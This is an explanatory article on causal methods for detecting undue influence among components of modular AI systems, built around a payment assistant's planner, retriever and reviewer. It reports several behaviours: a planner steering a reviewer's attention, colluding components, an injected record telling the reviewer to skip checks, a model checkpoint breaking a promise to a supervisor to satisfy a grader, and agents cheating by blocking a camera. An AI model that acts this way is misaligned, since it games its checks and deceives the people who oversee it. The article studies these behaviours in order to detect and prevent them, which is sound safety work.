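# Causal influence analysis for detecting undue influence between components of a modular AI system

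## Modular AI systems and the routes by which one component affects another

A modular AI system consists of several parts that pass information to one another, such as a search tool, a language model that drafts an answer and a second model that checks the draft. Causal influence analysis identifies which parts affect which others, by what route and how strongly. It can be used to detect undue influence, meaning influence on a decision that a part is not permitted to exert, or exerts by a route it should not use. Influence alone does not indicate a fault, because the parts must affect each other for the system to work.

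Interest in modular AI systems predates current AI products. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argued that general intelligence could come from a growing collection of task-focused services, with no need for a single unified agent. Such systems are now usually called compound AI systems. *From Standalone LLMs to Integrated Intelligence* (Chen, Ye and Wang, 2025), a survey of more than 220 papers, defines them as modular architectures that join large language models to outside components such as retrievers, planners, memory and tools.

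A component is any part of an AI system with its own inputs and outputs. It can be a separate model, a separate tool, or an identifiable part of one network. A channel is any route, intended or not, by which one component's state can affect another's.

### Pipelines, teams and divided networks

In a pipeline, models and tools run in an order largely set by the designer. In retrieval-augmented generation, a common case, a retriever searches a document store and passes the best matches to a language model, which uses them to write an answer. Chen and colleagues describe a longer pipeline, a research assistant that accepts pictures as well as text. An encoder turns the picture into vectors, a retriever uses them to fetch documents, an agent splits up the task and calls tools, and an orchestration layer assembles the reply, triggering more retrieval if needed.

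*Compound AI Systems Optimization* (Lee, Yi and colleagues, 2025) gives these systems a common notation, representing each system as a directed graph. Each node i applies an operation to its input X_i and produces an output Y_i = f_i(X_i; Θ_i), where Θ_i stands for the node's settings, both numerical (model weights) and textual (its prompt). Each possible edge from node i to node j has a switch c_ij(τ), which equals 1 or 0 depending on τ, the state of the run. Node j's input consists of the outputs of every node whose switch to j is on, joined end to end. One request may turn on an edge that another leaves off, so a test on a handful of ordinary requests can miss a route of influence. The graph also omits any channel that its designer did not include, such as a log file that two nodes both read and write.

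In a team of language-model agents, each agent is a language model that selects its own sequence of actions and tool calls in pursuit of a goal, and the agents exchange plans, reports and verdicts. In *HTN-Orchestrate* (2026), a framework for such teams, the Planner receives the user's question, the current task, summaries of finished tasks and the context of any restart. The Verifier receives the proposed answer, the original task and supporting reports. The instructions also call for a verifier that "re-confirms with independent searches". Those searches give the Verifier its own source of evidence, but an error in the supporting reports can still affect the verdict. Testing each agent alone would not reveal this route. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of verification methods, argues more generally that verifying agents one at a time is insufficient once they communicate and delegate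 trust.

The components can also be parts of one learned system. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) sketches six modules: a configurator that prepares the others for a task, a perception module, a world model that predicts what will happen next, a cost module, an actor that proposes actions, and a short-term memory. The cost module includes a critic, which forecasts future costs. LeCun assumed that gradients, the signals used to adjust a network during training, could flow from each module back to the ones upstream of it. In *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (2025), Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues built a working system with three of these parts: a world model, an actor and a critic. The actor and critic receive the world model's internal state but not the raw input, so neither can use information that the world model leaves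 out.

During training, components can affect each other in ways that a diagram of the running system does not show. *Multimodal Dreaming* (2025) blocked gradients between the world model and the policy, the network that chooses actions, so that neither would directly alter the other. But the world model still trains on data that the current policy collects, so the policy shapes it indirectly. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a policy, a critic and a world model as separate adapters, small sets of trainable weights, on one base model. During training, the world model predicts the result of each action the policy might take, the critic values the prediction, and the comparison is used to adjust the policy. Success on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in text form, rose from 63.5% with the standard method to 87.5%. After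 training, the policy runs alone, so a diagram of the deployed agent would omit the world model and critic that helped shape its behaviour.

### The payment assistant and its causal graph

A user might ask a payment assistant to pay a roofer's March invoice. A retriever looks up the roofer's account details, a planner drafts the transfer, and a reviewer must approve it before any money is sent.

The causal graph has five nodes: the user request, the retriever's output (the record), the planner's output (the draft), the reviewer's output (the verdict) and the transfer. Arrows run from the request to the record, the draft and the verdict, because all three components read the request. The record has arrows to the draft and the verdict. The draft has arrows to the verdict and to the transfer, whose amount and destination it sets. The last arrow runs from the verdict to the transfer.

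Each arrow stands for direct causation, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) explains, one variable is a direct cause of another only relative to a chosen set of variables. Adding a node for a program that reformats the draft before the reviewer sees it splits the single arrow from draft to verdict into two. A missing arrow means that one variable does not directly cause the other. Two components can still behave alike when neither affects the other, because a third factor, called a common cause, affects both. By convention, a double-headed arrow marks a common cause that the graph leaves out. If the planner and the reviewer run on the same base model, that model's tendencies are a common cause, and the graph above is wrong without a double-headed arrow between draft and verdict.

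An intervention, written do(X = x), sets a variable X to a chosen value x. It overrides whatever normally determines X and leaves every other mechanism unchanged, which in the graph means deleting the arrows that point into X. For example, if we intervene by replacing the planner's draft with a fixed text, the request and the record stay the same, but the verdict and the transfer may change. In a run with many steps, every step after the intervention must be run again, because each may depend on any earlier step. *CausalFlow* (2026), a method for explaining agent failures, therefore re-executes every step after the one it alters.

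Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, built his definitions on this operation. The total effect of changing X from a baseline x* to x is the whole resulting change in the average value of an outcome Y:

TE = E[Y | do(X = x)] − E[Y | do(X = x*)]

A direct effect is the part of the change that does not pass through a specified intermediate variable Z. The simplest version, the controlled direct effect, holds Z at a fixed value z in both cases:

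CDE = E[Y | do(X = x), do(Z = z)] − E[Y | do(X = x*), do(Z = z)]

*EDGE* (2026) applies the same idea to agent systems. To test whether one error in a run causes another, it rewrites the step that contains the first error and reruns the later steps, holding all tool outputs at their original values. It counts only reruns in which a separate check confirms that the first error is gone. Any change in the second error must then have come through the agent's reasoning, because the tool outputs are fixed.

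Total and direct effects can differ sharply. Suppose the planner copies the account number from the record into the draft, and the reviewer approves whenever the two numbers match. If the genuine record is replaced with one that contains a fraudster's account number, the planner copies the false number and the reviewer still approves. Counting approval as 1 and rejection as 0, the total effect of the record on the verdict is 1 − 1 = 0. If the draft is held at the genuine number while the record is replaced, the reviewer rejects, so the controlled direct effect is 0 − 1 = −1. When the draft is not held fixed, the money goes to the fraudster, so the record has the largest possible effect on the transfer. An analyst who measured only the record's total effect on the verdict would miss this influence.

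The direct and indirect effects also do not add up to the total effect. The indirect effect, which runs through the draft, is found by keeping the genuine record and giving the reviewer the draft that the false record would have produced. The reviewer rejects, so this effect is also −1, and the two effects sum to −2, not 0. Pearl proved instead that the total effect equals the indirect effect of the change minus the direct effect of the reverse change, with the intermediate variable left at the value it had before the reversal. Here the reverse change restores the genuine record beside the false draft, which turns approval into rejection, so the total effect is −1 − (−1) = 0. Reading direct and indirect effects as percentage shares of a total is therefore a mistake in a system full of consistency checks.

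### Agreement without influence, influence without agreement

Even if the payment assistant's log shows that the reviewer nearly always approves what the planner drafts, it does not follow that the planner sways the reviewer.

One reason two components can fail together without either affecting the other is that they share a common cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020) gives the example of a theatre troupe whose two leading actors eat at the same restaurants. The food is tainted on 10% of nights. Each actor has an 80% chance of falling ill if it is tainted and a 10% chance if it is not, or 17% overall. If the illnesses were independent, both actors would be ill on 2.89% of nights (0.17 × 0.17), but the actual figure is 7.3%. These figures also imply that seeing the leading lady ill raises the probability that the leading man is ill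 from 17% to about 43%, whereas making her ill by some other means would leave it at 17%. The same arithmetic applies if a planner and a reviewer are both more likely to make errors when an invoice has a confusing format.

Agreement can also come from the reviewer's default. *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments* (2026) tests teams of planners and executors. Its prompt for the plan verifier makes approval the default and limits requests for revision to concrete defects that a different plan would fix. This default is sensible because earlier work had found that models flag too many faults when they correct themselves. But a verifier with that default will agree with most plans even if their wording has no effect on it. The two components may also agree because both are right.

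Influence can also leave no trace in the log. Suppose the planner writes "urgent" on every draft that lacks supporting papers and on no others. The reviewer approves 80% of complete drafts. It would approve only 40% of incomplete ones without the word "urgent", but approves 80% with it. The approval rate in the log is then the same with and without the word, even though deleting it from the incomplete drafts would halve their approvals. The missing papers lower approval directly and raise it through the word "urgent", and the two effects cancel. For linear models, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a proof that exact cancellation requires a vanishingly rare combination of parameters. That offers little reassurance here, because the reviewer that matches account numbers is not a linear model and its cancellation follows from its design. In a log of a few hundred payments, near-cancellation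 would also be hard to distinguish from exact cancellation.

Influence may even appear as disagreement. A reviewer that rejected everything marked "urgent" would be responding to the planner's wording just as surely.

### Three classes of dependence

The Delegation Risk framework, an undated set of web pages, provides terms for these cases. It defines the risk of delegating a task as the probability of each way the task could go wrong times the damage that would result, summed over all of them. In *Types of Entanglement*, it divides dependence into three classes and explains them by analogy with an office of clerks and reviewers.

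Passive entanglement means shared blind spots, as when two clerks miss the same frauds because they trained at the same institution and use the same manual. Active entanglement is influence through outputs. A clerk who summarises a case shapes the reviewer's decision by emphasising some facts over others, with or without malice. Adversarial entanglement is coordination, as when the clerk and reviewer privately agree on something that benefits them both at the organisation's expense.

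Shared blind spots, such as correlated errors produced by joint training, correspond to a common cause in the graph, and influence through outputs corresponds to a directed path. Coordination is harder to place. The framework includes secret messages, which are a channel, but it also includes two agents that act in concert without communicating because they reason alike, which looks more like a common cause. Both cases belong to the class because the components work against the people they serve, which a causal graph does not show. The active class includes the reviewer's reading of the planner's draft, which the payment assistant needs in order to work. The classes therefore describe how a dependence arises, but not whether the design permits it.

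*Detecting Influence*, another page of the framework, recommends testing whether a clerk is swaying a reviewer by holding the facts of the case fixed, changing how the clerk frames them, and seeing whether the decision changes. This is an intervention, and it is sound advice. The framework also proposes an influence score, which is the probability that B fails when A fails minus the probability that B fails when A succeeds. This score uses only observation, and for the two actors it is about 0.43 − 0.12 = 0.31, although neither influences the other. The framework is a conceptual proposal with no experimental data. Its *Introduction* says that it does not provide empirically validated protocols and calls the application to AI "largely untested at scale".

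### Channels, measurements and norms

Analysing a system like the payment assistant means finding the channels between components, measuring the influence that passes along them, and judging that influence against a norm. The search for channels has to cover shared files, shared models and training history as well as the designer's diagram. Measuring influence requires an intervention, a baseline and a choice of outcome. In the case of the false account number, the result can depend heavily on whether the chosen outcome is the verdict or the transfer.

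The norm for which influences are undue has to come from outside the causal model. The retriever is allowed to determine which account number goes into the draft, but not whether the reviewer approves it. An instruction in the record for the reviewer to skip its checks would therefore be undue influence, even if it changed the verdict less often than a genuine account number does.

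## What makes influence undue

A norm can define undue influence by which sources may decide a question, by the route the influence takes, by what a component gains from exerting it, or by whether the influence is new. These criteria give different results even for ordinary payments. Four cases show how, and in each the user has asked the payment assistant to pay a roofer called Alice.

In the simplest case, the retriever's record supplies Alice's account number and the planner copies it into the draft. In another, the record names a different payee and the planner drafts a transfer to that person. The planner can also influence the reviewer. It may write confidently about every payment simply because its base model writes that way, and the reviewer may approve more drafts as a result. Or it may tailor its drafts to a habit of the reviewer. For example, if the reviewer tends to skip the attached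 invoice when a draft mentions earlier payments to the same supplier, a planner whose training rewarded approved drafts might learn to mention such payments, truthfully, whenever there were any.

### Permission

Whether influence is permitted depends on both the source and the decision. For each pair, a designer records whether the source may determine the decision, may supply information for it, or may not affect it. In the payment assistant, the user determines the payee. The record determines the account number but may not affect the payee. The reviewer determines the verdict, and the planner's draft supplies information for it.

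The matching test is an intervention in which an analyst holds the user's request fixed and swaps in a record that names someone else. If the payee in the draft changes, the record has influenced a decision without permission. Computer security researchers use the term noninterference for the strict form of this requirement, under which an unauthorised source must have no effect at all.

The account number passes this test because the record is allowed to determine that field. A fraudster's account number filed under Alice's name would pass for the same reason. The different payee fails because only the user can redirect the money, even if the record is accurate and Alice has sold her business to the person named. The test checks only whether the record is allowed to determine a field, so a system needs a separate check for whether the record is true.

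The permissions criterion is little help in judging the planner's influence on the reviewer. The reviewer is allowed to use the planner's draft in reaching its verdict, so some effect is expected, but a list of permissions does not separate the effect of the draft's figures from the effect of its tone. A designer could add a rule about tone, but that rule would restrict how the planner may influence the reviewer rather than which components may do so.

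### Path

Discrimination law has long dealt with the same difficulty. An employer is not responsible for gender's effect on hiring through qualifications, but must show that gender does not affect the decision directly. *Direct and Indirect Effects* quotes a court that asked whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race and everything else had been the same. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) describes the general idea that a sensitive attribute may legitimately affect a decision only along certain paths of a causal graph.

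Pearl's definition of a path-specific effect makes this precise. It starts with a set of arrows g and a change in X from a baseline x* to x. Each variable receives its parent's updated value along arrows in g, and the value the parent would have had under x* along all other arrows. The path-specific effect is the total effect of the change in this modified model. The method switches off arrows but leaves variables free to change, which matters when an intermediate variable lies on both an allowed path and a forbidden one.

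To use the definition on the planner, split the draft into its substance S (figures, dates, documents cited) and its tone T. Both depend on the planner's state X, and both affect the verdict V. The effect that travels through tone alone is

PSE = E[V(S_x*, T_x)] − E[V(S_x*, T_x*)]

where V(s, t) is the verdict on a draft with substance s and tone t. If the reviewer approves 60% of plainly worded drafts and 75% of drafts with the same substance in confident wording, the effect through tone is 0.15.

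The definition does not specify which paths are acceptable. *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017) addresses this by defining a resolving variable as one that the protected attribute influences in a way we accept as non-discriminatory. Its example is admissions at Berkeley, where women had a lower admission rate than men across the university but a slightly higher one after adjustment for department, because women applied more often to competitive departments. Department choice is a resolving variable if we accept it as a legitimate reason for the difference. A variable shows unresolved discrimination if it is not itself resolving and a directed path reaches it from the protected attribute without passing through a resolving variable.

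In the payment assistant, the planner's state takes the place of the protected attribute, and substance is resolving but tone is not. The confident tone therefore fails. The account number passes because its influence runs through a field that the designer has marked as evidence. Whether the different payee passes depends on how finely the designer draws the graph. If the record is a single node, the payee and the account number share an arrow, so both pass. If each field has its own node, the designer can mark the account number as resolving and leave the payee unmarked.

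Kilbertus and colleagues call this the skeptic viewpoint, because it treats every path as a problem until a resolving variable justifies it. Their benevolent viewpoint permits every path except those through a named proxy. For tone, it would require that

P(V | do(T = t)) = P(V | do(T = t′)) for all tones t and t′.

This is easier to test, since the designer has to name only what is forbidden, but it misses anything the designer fails to name. Because it compares overall probabilities, it would also miss the effect of a confident tone that raised approval for half the drafts and lowered it by the same amount for the rest.

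The tailored draft is harder to judge. A true sentence about earlier payments is relevant evidence, so it counts as substance and passes. But it also lowers the reviewer's attention, so the reviewer examines less of the invoice. If the evidence examined is treated as a resolving variable, it blocks this path and the influence still passes. *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* (2018) applies a stricter rule, under which a variable downstream of an unfair step carries the unfair part of the effect, and a fair prediction has to disregard that part. By this standard, the evidence examined carries whatever was wrong with how the draft steered attention. The stricter rule seems better for reviewers, since a component that controls what a reviewer reads can control the verdict without making a false statement.

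### Separating tone from substance

An analyst cannot apply the path criterion from logs alone. Kilbertus and colleagues proved that no test based only on the joint distribution of the data can determine in general whether a predictor shows unresolved discrimination, even given the resolving variables. Their proof uses two graphs that can generate identical data, although only one contains the forbidden path. Such coincidences violate faithfulness, the assumption that independence in the data reflects a missing path in the graph. They argue that these violations arise naturally when people design predictors.

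Even experiments cannot always separate direct from indirect effects. *Causal Diagrams for Interference* (2014) restates a result by Avin, Shpitser and Pearl that, in most settings, these effects cannot be estimated if some variable W responds to the cause and then affects the outcome along both an active path and a deactivated one. W is called a recanting witness because the calculation needs it to take two values at once. The planner's certainty about a payment could be a recanting witness, since it affects both the documents the planner cites and the firmness of its wording. Isolating the effect of tone would require high certainty for the wording and ordinary certainty for the citations in the same run.

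This problem is nearly impossible to overcome in a drug trial, because researchers can rarely test the same person both with and without treatment. It is easier to handle in software. A tester who fixes the random seed can run the planner twice on the same request, then give the reviewer a draft that combines the substance of one run with the tone of the other. It is still hard to write that draft so that only the tone changes.

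Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, developed a method for this problem. They studied reward models, which score a language model's answers, and wanted the causal effect of a single attribute such as sentiment. Comparing the average scores of positive and negative texts fails if the negative texts also contain more typos. Asking a language model to flip the sentiment of each text fails as well, because the rewriter fixes typos along the way. The solution is to rewrite twice. For a draft y that is already confident, the estimate for a reviewer would be

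δ = V(Re(Re(y, plain), confident)) − V(Re(y, plain))

where Re(y, w) rewrites y in tone w. Both drafts in the comparison have passed through the rewriter, so its tidying tends to cancel. The authors prove that the average is unbiased if the rewriter's side changes do not depend on the direction of the rewrite and if those changes add to the score without interacting with the attribute. The second assumption is doubtful for a reviewer that approves or rejects, because a corrected typo might matter only in a borderline draft.

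There is good evidence that style affects verdicts. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people each judge one written debate about who committed the crime in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used a style aimed at a known bias: technical jargon, logical fallacies, greater length, or repeated anchoring on early information. The side using the style was right in half of these debates and wrong in the other half. Judgments moved towards that side by 8.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). Estimates for the four individual styles ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, and none was statistically significant.

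This figure doesn't measure the effect of tone in general, because the researchers kept a styled debate only if it moved at least one of six language-model judges towards the styled side and moved none away. The longer arguments also contained an extra supporting reason, which is a difference in substance. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) tested assertive phrasing more directly on automated judges by making one of two candidate answers sound more confident. This shifted the outcome probability towards that answer by 0.04 to 0.11 under the baseline judging procedure, 0.08 to 0.14 under the most susceptible procedure and at most 0.02 under the most resistant. The size of a tone effect therefore depends on how the reviewer works as well as on how the planner writes, and changing the reviewer's procedure may be the easier fix.

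### Incentive

The incentive criterion concerns whether a component would gain from controlling another. Its main tool is the causal influence diagram, a causal graph with three kinds of node. Decision nodes represent an agent's choices, utility nodes what its training optimises, and structure nodes everything else. Arrows into a decision node show what the agent observes before choosing.

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, used these diagrams to define an instrumental control incentive. With a single decision D and total utility U, the incentive exists on a variable X if, for every optimal policy π* and some decision d,

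E_π*[U_{X_d} | pa_D] ≠ E_π*[U | pa_D]

where pa_D is what the agent observes and U_{X_d} is the utility if X took the value it would have had under d while D's other effects stayed as they were. In Pearl's terms this is an indirect effect of the decision on utility by way of X.

In the example of the planner that tailors its drafts, let X be the reviewer's attention. Suppose an invoice contains a discrepancy, and the reviewer approves the draft 90% of the time when it skims and 30% of the time when it reads the invoice. Approval gives the planner a reward of 1. Under the planner's best policy, the draft mentions earlier payments, the reviewer skims, and the expected reward is 0.9. If the draft stays the same but the reviewer's attention is set to the level a plain draft would have produced, the reviewer reads the invoice and the expected reward falls to 0.3. Because the two values differ,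 the planner has an instrumental control incentive on the reviewer's attention.

The numbers are not necessary for a first screening. Everitt and colleagues proved that a diagram with a single decision admits such an incentive on X if and only if it contains a directed path from the decision to a utility node that passes through X:

D → … → X → … → U

The planner's diagram has the path draft → attention → verdict → reward, so it admits the incentive. It also has the path draft → substance → verdict → reward, which is why the planner learns to write useful drafts at all. The diagram does not distinguish the welcome incentive from the unwelcome one. It also does not show their relative strength, as the paper acknowledges.

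This criterion covers neither the planner's confident tone nor the retriever's influence. If the reviewer's verdict did not affect the planner's training, no path runs from the tone through the reviewer to the planner's reward. The tone's effect on the reviewer is then a side effect, which the definition deliberately excludes. The retriever is a search index with no utility node, so it has no incentive to supply either the account number or the different payee. Whoever planted the false payee had an obvious incentive, but an analyst would have to suspect that person already to include them in the diagram.

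An incentive also does not guarantee that a component acts on it, since training may be too short or the model too weak. A behavioural test can show whether it does. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, fine-tuned two copies of the same model on synthetic documents that implied opposite preferences in the grader, the process that scores the model's work. One task forced the model to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and finishing the job. A late training checkpoint of OpenAI's o3 broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards task completion, and 9% of the time when they described one that rewards honesty. An earlier checkpoint broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. The checkpoints came from a run without safety training, so the rates do not describe released models.

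The same design would work for the tailored draft. A tester would give two copies of the planner opposite beliefs about what the reviewer skips, send both the same payment, and compare the drafts. Højmark and colleagues instilled the beliefs through training because a capable model may disbelieve a preference stated in its prompt, or recognise the prompt as a test. A planner merely told about the reviewer's habits could react the same way.

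### Removing the incentive

The simplest remedy is to change what the component is rewarded for. In an example from Everitt and colleagues, a recommender system that is rewarded for clicks has an incentive to change users' opinions so that their clicks become easier to predict. Rewarding it instead for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of users' original preferences removes that incentive. Similarly, the planner could be scored by checking the draft against the invoice, regardless of what the reviewer decides, so that no causal path runs from the draft through the reviewer's attention to the reward.

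Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, generalised this approach. They divide the environment into ordinary state and delicate state. Delicate state is hard to specify a reward for and vulnerable to deliberate manipulation, as a person's political beliefs are. They then train the agent on the part of its effect on reward that does not pass through the delicate state Z. In practice, the training procedure scores each action a as though Z had developed as it would have under a default action ā:

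U(a, Z_ā) in place of U(a, Z_a)

For the planner, Z is the reviewer's attention and ā could be a plain template draft. The planner would earn reward only for approvals that its draft would still have received if the reviewer had read it as closely as they would read the template.

In a toy experiment, an agent can reach an ice cream by a long path for a reward of 1, or by a short path, where a person is standing, for a reward of 10. A standard agent pushes the person into a river and takes the short path. An agent trained on the path-specific objective takes the long path. If the person ends up in the river by accident, though, this agent takes the short path too. The designers regard this as sensible flexibility, but for a planner it is a weakness. A planner trained this way would have no reason to make the reviewer inattentive, but it could still benefit from a reviewer that was inattentive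 for some other reason.

A second experiment, in a simulated recommender system, showed a more serious limit. The method slowed the drift in users' preferences without loss of accuracy, but it did not stop the drift, because the simulated users grew more interested in whatever they saw and even random recommendations changed their preferences. Removing an incentive makes a system safe only if the delicate state is stable, meaning that actions not aimed at it rarely do damage. Farquhar and colleagues describe proving stability as an open challenge. The planner's confident tone is an example of instability, because it sways the reviewer even though the planner gains nothing from it.

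The method also requires a correct causal graph, a way to observe the delicate state, and a decision about what counts as delicate. Beyond a single time step, experiments alone cannot generally identify the path-specific effects involved, though a simulation can under further assumptions. This identification problem is less severe for components that a tester can copy and rerun than for human users.

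Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) extend this approach to longer tasks in *MONA*. They train an agent to maximise only the reward for its current step plus an overseer's rating of how useful the step looks for the future. The rating must not depend on what happens afterwards. They prove that this agent has a control incentive over the current state, reward and approval rating, but none over later states and rewards, whereas an ordinary agent has incentives over all of them. Ordinary training could teach a planner to build up the reviewer's trust with a run of easy payments and then submit a bad one, and MONA removes the incentive to do so. The agent still has an incentive to persuade the overseer to approve the current step, so if the reviewer supplied the rating, the planner would still have reason to submit the tailored draft.

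The source of the approval rating also matters. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, replaced the ideal overseer with a learned one in a small grid game where the agent can cheat by blocking a camera. The best calibrated version produced no cheating, but the agent behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under ideal approval. Training lasted 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work. Because the agent seldom completed the task, the lack of cheating is weak evidence about whether it would cheat.

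These results treat the agent as the only decision-maker. If the reviewer also learns, it is a second decision-maker, and the planner's best policy depends on the reviewer's policy. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) extends causal interventions to games and uses them to modify incentive structures to meet a specification. This is the natural framework for a planner and reviewer trained together.

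### Departure from a trusted baseline

An analyst can use a baseline to identify suspect influence without a theory of permission, paths or incentives. The analyst measures each influence during a period when the system worked acceptably, and treats a later measurement as suspect if it differs by more than some threshold. For example, if confident wording raised approval by 2 points in the spring and 15 points in the autumn, the increase is worth investigating.

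Comparing against a baseline misses any faults the system already had when the baseline was recorded. If the planner's tone swayed the reviewer from the first day, the comparison finds nothing. It flags the tailored draft when the planner first learns to tailor, but not if the planner learned this before the trusted period began. It can also miss gradual change if the analyst keeps updating the baseline.

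Harmless changes can cause the opposite error, a false alarm. If Alice opens a new bank account, her record supplies an account number that the system has never used, and her payment goes there. Suppose that 200 of 10,000 monthly payments involve a genuine change of bank details and 5 involve a fraudulent one. An alarm that catches every change flags 205 payments, about 98% of them legitimate. That may be acceptable for large transfers, where a phone call to check takes little effort compared with the possible loss, but a definition of undue influence that included every change would misclassify the 200 genuine ones.

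A different baseline avoids part of the problem. In their work on path-specific objectives, Farquhar and colleagues compare three baselines: the current delicate state, a forecast of how it would develop naturally, and the state that would result under a trusted policy. The trusted policy is the most principled choice where a good simulation exists. For the payment assistant, this means replacing the planner with a simple program that fills in a template, and measuring how much more the real planner influences the reviewer. This comparison does not depend on history, so it would detect a confident tone that had been there from the start. But it would also flag a planner that persuades the reviewer more often because it finds better evidence.

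Choosing a baseline requires a judgement about what is normal. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) make this point about recommender systems in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*. Treating any change from a user's initial state as harmful is wrong, because people change anyway, often for the better. Comparing with a world that has no recommender means deciding what that world looks like, and users might become more polarised there too.

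### Manipulation and undue influence between people

Carroll and colleagues characterise manipulation along four axes: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. Incentive applies to components unchanged, because it is defined with the same diagrams that apply to the planner. The other three axes need to be adapted for components.

They consider a system to have intent when it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective, but they acknowledge that researchers have not agreed on how to measure this. One of the approaches they review tests whether a system would adapt its behaviour if its actions had different consequences. A tester can run this test on a planner without attributing a will to it, by changing the reviewer's habits, giving the planner a chance to learn them, and checking whether its drafts change to match.

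However, the damage may not depend much on intent. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested models that judge answers to questions about images. With the image, question and answer held fixed, ordinary plausible explanations shifted the verdicts about as much as deliberate persuasion did. If undue influence required intent, those ordinary explanations would not count, and neither would the confident tone.

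Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how a system is trying to change them. It matters between people because nobody can consent to or resist an influence they do not notice. A reviewer component cannot give consent, so the useful test for components is whether the people who run the system can see the influence in the draft or in the reviewer's stated reasons. The tailored draft is covert by this standard even though every word of it is in the log, because a reader would need to know the reviewer's habit to understand the sentence's purpose.

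Harm applies to the user, whose money is at stake, and not to the reviewer. It measures how much an influence matters, but it is a poor test of whether the influence is undue. For example, a record that redirects a payment to the correct new owner of Alice's business harms nobody, but it still takes away a decision that belongs to the user.

The legal doctrine of undue influence allows a court to set aside a contract or gift when one party obtained the other's consent through improper pressure or by abusing a relationship of trust. English law does not always require direct proof. In Royal Bank of Scotland v Etridge (No 2) (2001), the House of Lords explained that it is normally enough to show that the complainant placed trust and confidence in the other party and that the transaction calls for explanation, unless the other side offers a satisfactory answer. Evidence of independent advice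 can help provide that answer, but it is not always enough.

Much of this structure applies to components. The reviewer's reliance on the planner's account of the invoice corresponds to the relationship of trust, and a large transfer to a new payee calls for explanation. Like a court, a system could put the burden on the transaction, by holding the payment until a check independent of the planner supports it. *Types of Entanglement* recommends giving verifiers raw inputs rather than summaries written by the component they are checking, which is the equivalent of independent advice.

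The legal idea of a free will overborne does not carry over to AI components. A possible substitute is the reviewer's sensitivity to evidence. If the verdict stops changing when the substance of the draft changes, the reviewer is no longer assessing the draft as it was meant to. An analyst can measure this sensitivity by altering the draft's substance and recording whether the verdict changes.

### Where the verdicts differ

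Only the permission criterion settles the case of the different payee without further assumptions, and only the path criterion catches a confident tone that was already present and that training did not reward. The incentive criterion is the most reliable for the tailored draft, but applying it requires knowing how the planner was trained. A sensible order is to write the permissions first, then divide the paths of each permitted influence into acceptable and unacceptable ones. Incentive analysis can then direct testing towards components whose training rewards influencing others, and departures from the baseline can prompt a closer look. The table assumes a baseline taken from the system's own past behaviour.

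| Case | Permission | Path | Incentive | Departure from baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The record supplies Alice's account number | Allowed | Allowed | None | Flagged if the number is new |
| The record names a different payee | Undue | Undue if the payee has its own node; otherwise missed | None for the retriever | Flagged if records have not done this before |
| The planner's habitual confident tone sways the reviewer | Allowed, unless a rule covers tone | Undue | None, if approval earns no reward | Missed if the habit is old |
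| The planner tailors true statements to the reviewer's habit | Allowed | Undue only if steering attention is a forbidden step | Present | Flagged only if the habit began after the trusted period |

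## Measuring the strength of causal influence

A forbidden path may carry almost no influence or may determine every payment, so an analyst also needs to measure the strength of its influence. The main measures can lead to opposite conclusions about the same reviewer. One compares average outcomes, and the others measure information in bits, where one bit is the information needed to answer a question with two equally likely answers. All logarithms here are to base 2.

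### Average causal effect

The average causal effect is the change in an outcome's average when an analyst switches an input from one value to another. For an input X and an outcome Y that can each be 0 or 1,

ACE = P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) − P(Y = 1 | do(X = 0))

This is the total effect of a two-valued input, and it is easy to estimate. If a reviewer approves about half of all drafts, 400 runs at each value of X give a 95% interval of about plus or minus 7 percentage points. *Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026) estimated an effect of this kind by comparing language-model reviewers' approval rates with and without a prompt telling another agent to influence them. Such a comparison has to keep every run in which the analyst assigned the prompt, even those in which the agent ignored it, because dropping those would leave two groups that differ in more than the prompt.

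A component can influence a verdict even when its average causal effect is 0. Suppose the draft gives a currency and the record gives the currency of the payee's account. Each is euros or pounds with equal probability, independently of the other. The reviewer rejects the payment whenever the two differ, so the verdict is their exclusive-or. The reviewer rejects half the payments whether the analyst sets the draft to euros or to pounds, so the draft's average causal effect is 0. The same is true of the record. Yet on any single payment, changing the draft's currency reverses the verdict.

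An analyst can find the effect by computing it separately for euro accounts and pound accounts, where it is +1 for one group and −1 for the other, but must first know which other input to hold fixed. The average also ignores any change in an outcome's spread, as O'Shaughnessy, Canal and colleagues (2020) point out in *Generative causal explanations of black-box classifiers*. If a planner's wording made a reviewer's risk scores erratic without changing their mean, the average would show no effect.

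### Mutual information

Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

I(X; Y) = Σ P(x, y) log [ P(x, y) / (P(x) P(y)) ]

The mutual information between two variables X and Y is 0 when they are independent and at most 1 bit when either has only two values. It covers every kind of statistical dependence, including cases where the spread of Y changes with X, and an analyst can compute it from logs.

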